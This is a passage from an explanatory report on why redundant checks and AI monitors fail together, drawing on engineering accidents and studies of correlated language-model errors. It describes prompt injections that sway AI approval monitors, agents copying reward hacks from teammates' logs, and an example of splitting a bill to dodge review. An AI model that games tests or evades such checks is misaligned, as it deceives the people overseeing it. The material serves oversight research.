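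Having several computers did not help, because the three primary computers used the same data and the same method. Their command and monitor channels, which check each other, calculated different orders for the elevators. But a difference counted as a fault only after it had lasted a set time, and by then the elevators had already moved. Another computer took over, and the nose dropped again less than three minutes after the first dive. Meanwhile, the crew dealt with constant stall and overspeed warnings, most of them false.

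Airbus redesigned how its computers process angles of attack, and the maker of the faulty unit improved its built-in tests. Yet the original design had met its safety target. Regulators allowed an event this severe no more than about once in ten million flight hours, and this was the only known case in over 28 million. The invoice agent could have a similar weakness if its monitor held any change to a supplier's bank details for a day and then accepted whatever details were on file.

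### A missing comparison: Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that reliance on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable to bad input. The Ethiopian investigation also blamed a false reading from a single source, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

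The aircraft already had the data needed to compare the two angles. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, each of the two flight computers had access to the other's information, but the design did not allow either computer to use it. That comparison takes very little computing, so a shortage of processing power is unlikely to be why the check was left out.

Boeing had relied on the pilots to deal with an MCAS malfunction and assumed, following official guidance, that they would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that this assumption was wrong, especially because MCAS activated repeatedly. The pilots had little chance of diagnosing the problem because Boeing had not told airlines or crews that MCAS existed.

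A crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) describes a sensor error of 21 degrees on that flight and suggests that a third pilot travelling in the cockpit was crucial in helping the crew. They had detected the fault, but the aircraft's log did not mention the continuous stall warning or the emergency checklist they had used, and the next crew took off without that information.

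According to World of Aviation, Boeing said after the Indonesian report that MCAS would compare both sensors. If they disagree, MCAS can stay off while the pilots fly the aircraft. As MCAS did before this change, the invoice agent might rely on a single reading, paying the amount that a scanner read from a bill without comparing it to the amount on the purchase order.

### Toyota's disputed watchdog

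After thousands of American drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated unexpectedly, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA to find out whether the electronic throttle could be responsible. For NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of software from a 2005 Camry. They also applied strong electromagnetic interference to six cars whose owners had complained.

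NASA's engineers found no software fault that would open a Toyota's throttle wide by itself, and considered the electronics an unlikely cause of such events. They added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". One possibility they described was a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system failed to detect. The US transport secretary went further, and IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

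In 2013, the software engineer Michael Barr testified against Toyota in an Oklahoma trial over a Camry crash. His team had spent about 18 months with the source code. In the slides for his testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he argued that several safety layers depended on one part of the program. The main processor ran 24 tasks. One, which he called Task X, calculated the throttle command, and another moved the throttle to match it. If Task X stopped, the other task would keep following the last command. Task X also contained the software's five fail-safe modes, so they would stop with it.

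A watchdog might have caught this, but NASA and Barr gave different accounts of how it worked.

| Point | NASA's account | Barr's account |
|---|---|---|
| What restarted the watchdog | The lowest-priority task | A timer routine that kept running when most tasks had stopped |
| Main processor's memory | Hardware corrected single-bit errors | No such hardware, contrary to what NASA had been told |
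| Monitor chip | Helped protect against major processor failures | Could not detect all of them, and NASA never received its code |

Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped. The watchdog responded to the loss of only one. Other checks responded to the loss of eight more, but for four of those, only if the driver changed the pressure on a pedal. The loss of the other fifteen went undetected in at least one vehicle test. In one demonstration with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the throttle stuck after a task stopped, the car passed 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

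According to Barr, the monitor chip could have prevented this by resetting the main processor whenever the driver braked and the throttle did not close. The chip already received the necessary signals and had enough memory and processing time, so the check would have added nothing to the cost of each car. A Toyota engineer testified that the company did not receive the chip's source code from its supplier and did not review the software.

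The jury awarded each victim $1.5 million in compensation, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), which includes Barr's own account. Toyota then settled the case.

Experts still dispute whether Task X caused the crash. The testers stopped tasks deliberately, which shows what happens when a task stops but not how often tasks stop on the road. Barr could not identify the defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence, but he thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped undetected. A later article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) disputed the technical basis of his testimony. Both sides had some commercial interest, since Barr was the plaintiffs' expert and the article's author disclosed that carmakers had since hired his company.

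There is better evidence for the watchdog's weaknesses than for the cause of the crash, though it comes mainly from the plaintiffs' experts. NASA noted that a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes, protects against electronic, software and mechanical failures, so it would help whichever side is right about the cause. After NASA's study, the U.S. Department of Transportation said the regulator was considering a rule to require brake overrides.

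### One update for every machine: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC.

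CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained new rules for recognising attacks. A definition file stated that each rule of this type could use 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never read it. One of the new rules required a specific value, so the program read past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows, the whole machine crashed too.

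CrowdStrike had a separate program, the Content Validator, to check new rules before release. The validator compared them with the definition file, so its checks also relied on there being 21 inputs. The company's 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the last position too. Four earlier releases in March and April had worked normally (CrowdStrike, *Executive Summary*, 2024), but none had used the 21st input, so they were poor evidence that the next release would work.

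Falcon needs deep access to Windows because it starts early and has to block attacks as they happen, but that access also lets a mistake in the monitor stop everything it protects. CrowdStrike added a check that prevents the program from reading past the end of its list, corrected the number of inputs and began testing every new set of rules individually. It also began releasing updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. If the faulty update had first gone to 1% of the affected machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 before CrowdStrike could stop it. But a staged release makes the remaining machines wait longer for protection against new attacks.

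By analogy, a company that sends one malformed rule to all its payment monitors at once could stop every invoice agent. If the agents keep running without their monitors, every payment could instead go through unchecked.

### Failures that never reach an accident report

Accident reports cannot provide a detection rate. Suppose investigators publish ten reports in which the same type of check failed. The reports could look identical whether the check had stopped 990 of 1,000 faults or missed all ten that ever occurred.

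Records of prevented accidents are rare. Lions noted that design reviews on a project the size of Ariane 5 deal successfully with "literally thousands of problems", but gave no exact count. The ATSB had better data on the type of unit that failed on Qantas 72. It found three cases of the same fault in more than 128 million hours of operation, and only one led to a sudden dive. The flight computers' filter may have handled the other two, but three cases are too few to estimate its reliability.

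Investigators also give the most attention to accidents that are deadly, expensive or famous, so these five cases cannot be used to estimate how often shared code causes trouble compared with shared data or a bad update. Publicity can distort even the initial reports. NASA found that complaints of unintended acceleration rose after news coverage, for other manufacturers as well as Toyota, and warned against using voluntary reports to calculate accident rates.

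After an accident, it is fairly easy to think of a check that would have prevented it, but harder to work out what that check would do the rest of the time. The Ariane inquiry made 14 recommendations without estimating how much processor time they would need or how many false alarms they might cause.

Investigations give much stronger evidence about how a particular failure happened, if the system left a record. The Ariane team recovered both units, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation. NASA had no such record for the Camry, which did not save the state of its software before an incident. A company using an invoice agent could log what the agent and monitor read before each decision, and record the bad payments the monitor stopped as well as those it missed.

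## Experiments on whether independently built programs and models make the same mistakes

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can measure how often separately built programs or models fail together, by giving many of them the same inputs and counting those on which more than one fails.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the early 1980s, engineers widely assumed that programs written by separate people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. The decision depended on 15 conditions, such as whether a set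 of points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set of 200 so that the test would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

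Programmers working 3,000 miles apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. Both failed on the same input 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent.

Several of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in every case where the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer after rounding. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but in only eight cases did it make more than one program fail.

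### The critics and later experiments

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, an early advocate of using several versions of a program, and his former students. They called the experiment a class project with casual methods, too little testing and a task too small to allow much variety. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200-case check. The critics' latest specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the interceptor, but it prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers fewer ways to differ.

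The critics also said that their own programs had contained almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested whether those programs failed on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of two programs had sometimes made both fail on the same inputs.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty programs agree with each other. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but Joseph's objection has more force for an invoice agent, which can hold a bill when two checks disagree, so two different wrong answers would still stop the payment. The objection would not have changed the numbers in this experiment, though, because each program produced 241 yes-or-no outputs, and two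 programs that both get the same output wrong necessarily agree. When researchers repeated the vote on each output separately, the results were the same.

NASA then sponsored a larger experiment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes how 60 programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program. The versions' failures were not independent either, but figures in Knight and Leveson's reply show that voting still helped.

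| Experiment | Programs | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three programs that vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| NASA | 20 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Kelly, a former student of Avižienis | 18 | 27% | 20% |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among groups of three programs removed about 94% of failures. The groups still failed in about 40 of every million cases, compared with about one in a million if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs but would have greatly overestimated how safe they made the system. Kelly's figures are harder to interpret because he used only 100 test cases and may have chosen difficult ones.

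Better testing might prevent some shared failures. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in 20 programs, but only seven of them tended to make programs fail together. Some of these appeared in as many as 14 programs, but most of the seven were trivial and proper testing would have found them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight other programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures, so it is unclear how much testing helps in general.

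### The same task for coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with language models in place of students. The researchers asked five coding-agent systems, which ran 23 models between them, to write programs from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes in a million further cases.

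Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using a different programming language often did not change which cases failed. Among pairs of programs written in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed in exactly the same cases. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems.

The most common mistake was again in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, although a much smaller one would contain them.

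The researchers also tested majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting did little to correct the common mistakes. The worst groups still failed 419 times, close to the 429 failures of a single program at the 95th percentile.

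This experiment used only one specification and tried each combination of agent, model and language once. The models' training data also overlap, much as the students' courses did. But the result is fairly discouraging for a company that wants a second opinion on its invoice agent's code, because a program written in another language by another company's agent may contain the same mistake.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

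Researchers have studied far more language models than programs, usually by giving the models multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This measure leaves out questions that either model gets right, so two models do not appear similar merely because both are accurate.

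| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Even models trained differently would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models seem to share an error. Similar training therefore does not explain the whole gap in the table. Whatever the cause of a shared error, a monitor that favors the same wrong answer as the agent will approve it.

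Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models agree more often. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Choosing a monitor from a different company therefore removes only part of the overlap, and choosing the most accurate one may add some back. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between them.

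A simulated job market showed that a large panel of models can add little. Each of up to 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't reflect only shared mistakes, but for most of them, adding the twentieth employer barely improved their chances.

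These shared mistakes affect models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrates models more accurate than itself because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A company that uses a model to estimate its agent's error rate could therefore underestimate that rate, even if the judge is more accurate than the agent.

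Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied such judges with a different measure of similarity, called CAPA. It compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of ten-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong options, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/9, or about 81.1% of the questions. If they actually agree on 87%, their CAPA is (87 − 81.1)/(100 − 81.1), or about 0.31. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent mistakes would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it treats a model that is 51%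 sure of an answer almost the same as one that is 49% sure.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

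Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Kim and colleagues had found the same pattern using a different measure, but both studies drew partly on the same leaderboard, and neither tested agents at work.

Better models can make a safer pair even if their mistakes overlap more. Suppose an agent misjudges 10% of bills and its monitor misses 40% of those mistakes, so 4% of bills are misjudged without being caught. A newer agent might misjudge only 2% of bills, while a newer monitor that is more similar to the agent misses 60% of those mistakes. Only 1.2% of bills would then be misjudged without being caught, although the monitor would catch 40% of the agent's mistakes instead of 60%.

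### Predicting shared mistakes from ordinary text

A company that wants a monitor unlike its agent could test many candidates on bills with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to detect such differences without known answers. They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress the replies together.

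If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of one reply and *C*(*xy*) is the compressed size of two replies joined together, the distance between them is

(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*).

For instance, if two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If they had no patterns in common, they would take 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1. The raw distance also depends on which characters each model uses most. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in every reply, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance could explain. What remains reflects how the models put their text together. The correction was needed because without it, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure.

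The researchers then gave the same models ten unrelated sets of questions, with five attempts at each question. Among pairs of attempts in which at least one model was wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, again correcting for chance. Models whose writing differed more shared fewer mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance, the score for shared mistakes fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among the most different. Researchers more often measure differences in the meaning of replies, but these had almost no effect on the score, which was 0.141 for the pairs most similar in meaning and 0.139 for the most different.

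The distance between two models only weakly predicts whether they fail together. After Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure averaged −0.216. It was negative for all ten sets of questions, but the uncertainty range excluded zero for only four of them. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance. The researchers did not test whether choosing a more distant model improves a monitor. The method may help the company draw up a shortlist, but the company would still have to test the candidates on real bills.

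### Monitors that read the same document

In all these tests, every model read the same question. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gave different documents to monitors of an invoice agent and found that which document a monitor read mattered more than which model it used. The experiment combined four small language models with three sources of evidence to make twelve monitors. Each monitor read either the invoice e-mail, the supplier's record in the accounting system or the supplier's web portal, any of which contained enough information to check the payment. All twelve also read a short justification written by the agent.

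Some attacks put false information into one source. Others used text intended to persuade the monitors. The attacker tried either to get a fraudulent payment approved or to get a correct one blocked.

Zanolini analysed the results using an idea from distributed computing, the study of systems of connected computers. Engineers in that field list a system's fail-prone sets, the groups of components that might all fail at once, and then look for a decision rule that still works when any one of those groups fails. Zanolini built the lists from measurements, counting a monitor as failing under an attack if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

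A pilot study put all the monitors' failures into one list, and judged by that list, no rule could be both safe and useful. Which monitors failed together also depended on the attacker's aim. Zanolini therefore split the failures into two lists, one of approved frauds and one of blocked correct payments, and tested this approach on new payments with hypotheses and pass marks fixed in advance.

The list for frauds contained three groups, each made up of the four monitors that read one source. A forged invoice misled the monitors that read invoices and almost no others. The list for blocked payments contained groups of eight to ten monitors spread across all three sources, because every monitor read the justification and many of the small models followed instructions planted in it. Across all the attacks, reading the same source predicted well which monitors would fail together (rank correlation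 0.70), while sharing a base model had almost no predictive value (0.01).

Counting votes works badly here because a fraudulent payment and a correct one can get the same number of approvals. If an attacker forges the invoice for a fraudulent payment, the four monitors that read it may approve the payment while the other eight refuse. If persuasive text makes eight monitors refuse a correct payment, four approvals also remain. But in the first case all four approving monitors read the same document, while in the second they usually read at least two. Zanolini's rule therefore requires the approving monitors to have read at least two sources between them.

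| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Votes weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of votes | 33.2% |
| Simple majority | 57.1% |

The weighted vote was the best of the vote-counting rules. It approved about 0.1% of frauds, the same share as the two-source rule. Most payments in the test were under attack, so a company would block far fewer payments in ordinary use. The comparison between the rules is more informative than the percentages.

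The experiment found a weakness in the two-source rule. One attack made ten of the twelve monitors refuse correct payments, and the two that still approved both read the invoice e-mail. A forged invoice could produce the same two approvals for a fraudulent payment. No rule can approve the correct payment and refuse the fraudulent one if the monitors' verdicts are identical. Zanolini had predicted that this would not happen and reported that the prediction failed. For these twelve monitors, no rule is both safe and useful against every attack in the study.

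Adding a plain program as a thirteenth monitor solved the problem. This rule engine compared the payment's details with the supplier's record and did not interpret any text. Under the same attack, the rule engine and the two invoice readers approved the correct payments, which gave them approval from two sources. With the rule engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote count blocked 5.8%. Such a monitor would add little under a simple majority, since the models could outvote it.

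A rule engine will still reject a correct payment if someone forges the record it reads. The company would need three rule engines, each reading a separate, independent record, to keep paying when an attacker can forge any one record and persuade every model. Zanolini concedes that the language models would then be unnecessary for this task. They are useful when the evidence is a letter or contract that a simple program cannot read.

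Newer models resisted persuasion much better. In tests without pre-set hypotheses, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored the planted text in all but one case. A forged source still deceived each of them when they read it. Because almost nothing could persuade these models to block a payment, requiring two approvals out of three worked as well as counting sources, provided each monitor read a different source. If all three had read the forged invoice, they would have approved the fraud.

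Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the evidence appeared to show signs of tampering, while Astra and Argon refused none. Requiring every monitor to approve would have blocked all of those payments, but under the two-source rule the monitors that read the other two sources could still approve them.

These results come from invented payments, where each source was enough on its own to judge a payment. Real sources may be less independent. If the supplier's portal and the accounting system both copy bank details from one e-mail, they count as a single source. The monitors also checked only whether a payment matched its records. The $45,000 consultancy bill would have passed, because the supplier, account and amount were all correct.

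### Agents that take up cheating from their teammates

Programs and models can start out fairly independent and become less so once they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions required agents to report a task they could not complete and forbade writing code just to get past a test. Agents that wrote such code counted as cheating.

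Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents working in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 4% of those who saw only honest work in the record cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Suppose two agents work one after the other and these rates apply. If they cheated independently, both would cheat in 0.16% of cases. If the second agent can see that the first one's cheat succeeded, both will cheat in about 3.8% of cases, more than twenty times as often. A company that had measured each agent separately would not detect this increase.

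Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, even though it ran the same model as the agents. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat, probably because the record showed them code that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could do. Acceptance also affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible.

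Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

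Warnings worked best when they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether a cheat had succeeded, compared with 82% if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

Cheating did not always carry over to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely than others to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). The difference was small (39% versus 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Restarting agents without their old conversations might therefore restore some of their independence, although Vaid did not test this as a remedy.

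Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. Vaid did not test whether a monitor becomes more lenient after reading a record of accepted cheats.

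Invoice agents could pick up shortcuts in a similar way. If one agent splits the $45,000 bill into two payments of $22,500, each is below the $25,000 threshold for review, and a monitor that checks payments one at a time will approve both. Other agents that read the payment log may then do the same. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the company, this would mean checking for split bills before the payments enter the shared log. Removing rejected work from the log might also help, but nobody has tested this yet.

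## Experiments on models that check their own work

A monitor is least independent when the same model does the work and judges it. Both roles use the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. This setup is still common because it needs no second supplier and the model has already read everything relevant to the task.

### Early attempts at self-correction

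In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again, with no outside feedback. On school maths problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review. Many of the wrong options sounded relevant, and asking for a review seems to have pushed the model towards them.

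Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-checking, but some had used the answer key to stop the checking as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. Part of such a gain is automatic, because the model keeps every right answer and gets extra attempts at the wrong ones. Other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. On one writing task, the review prompt explained the requirements better than the first prompt did. When the first prompt included the better explanation, the model scored 81.8% without review and 75.1% with it.

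### What newer models do

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often check their work without being asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

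*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models checked their work after first reaching an answer, using five sets of maths problems. Over 90% of the checks confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and for most models under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The checks used between 17% and 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

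These figures make the checks look worse than they are, because a good check should confirm most answers if most are right. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and checking raises that to 83%, the checks have removed 15% of the mistakes, which is useful but far from what a safety engineer would want. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Self-assessment is less reliable for longer work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 software tasks that required changes to several files. A fresh copy of the same model then read each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The copy could explore the code but not run it.

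| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three models now have successors, so the gaps may differ today. Copies that saw only the task and the original code were slightly better at telling good work from bad than copies that read the solution, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

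### Mistakes that a model misses in its own answer

A model that fails to correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) / (accuracy when the mistake is the user's).

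If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the mistake and 20% of the time when the mistake is presented as its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models sometimes failed to correct wrong answers to even trivial sums.

Tsui traced the blind spot largely to training examples, which seldom show someone making a mistake and fixing it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Further training on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced it by 76% in one small model. Reasoning models, whose training contains many corrections, had little or no blind spot.

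The 64.5% figure refers to mistakes that Tsui planted. When Tsui presented the models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. Most of the remaining mistakes may reflect missing knowledge, which presenting them differently cannot supply.

Authorship also affects how models judge risk. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions either in a new conversation or in the conversation that had produced them. In one test on software fixes, the model rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% of the time when it rated its fix in the next turn, and 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the fix in one response.

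The bias mostly raised the ratings of bad work. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that a planted comment had led them to write. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. More reasoning did not reliably help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the earlier conversation rather than from knowing who wrote it.

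Developers can easily miss this effect because it is much weaker when a model rates work it didn't produce. In the same test on software fixes, the score was 0.99 for fixes from another model, even when the conversation presented them as the rater's own. A company that tested its self-check on a standard collection of bad bills could therefore overestimate how well the check would work on the agent's own mistakes.

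Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by people or other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) established self-preference and distinguished it from a model's ability to recognise its own text. Self-preference can be justified if the model's text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared models' judgements with known answers and found that much of the preference in capable models was justified. Harmful self-preference remained on questions that the judge itself got wrong. It was more pronounced in stronger models, although they made fewer such mistakes. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful preference.

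Newer models differ in whether they favour their own solutions. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of success were 23 points higher for its own solutions than for those of other models, while Gemini 3 Pro's were 19 points higher for GPT's solutions than for its own. Both overestimated success whichever model had written the solution.

### Changing the context, the prompt or the reviewer

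The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation, which the results of Khullar and colleagues support, though a direct test gave weaker support. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 mistakes in 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them with or without the conversation history. Each review's score combined the share of mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that were real. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6%, single reviews with the history 27.1%, and second reviews with the history 21.7%. Only the difference between the new conversation and the second review was statistically clear. The first version of the paper had claimed more, but Song later excluded a run whose records could not be verified.

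The two studies' results may differ because Song planted the mistakes, whereas self-attribution bias is strongest for work the model produced itself. Reviewing in a new conversation also loses information. If the invoice agent has learned from an e-mail that a supplier changed its name, a reviewer without the e-mail may put a valid payment on hold.

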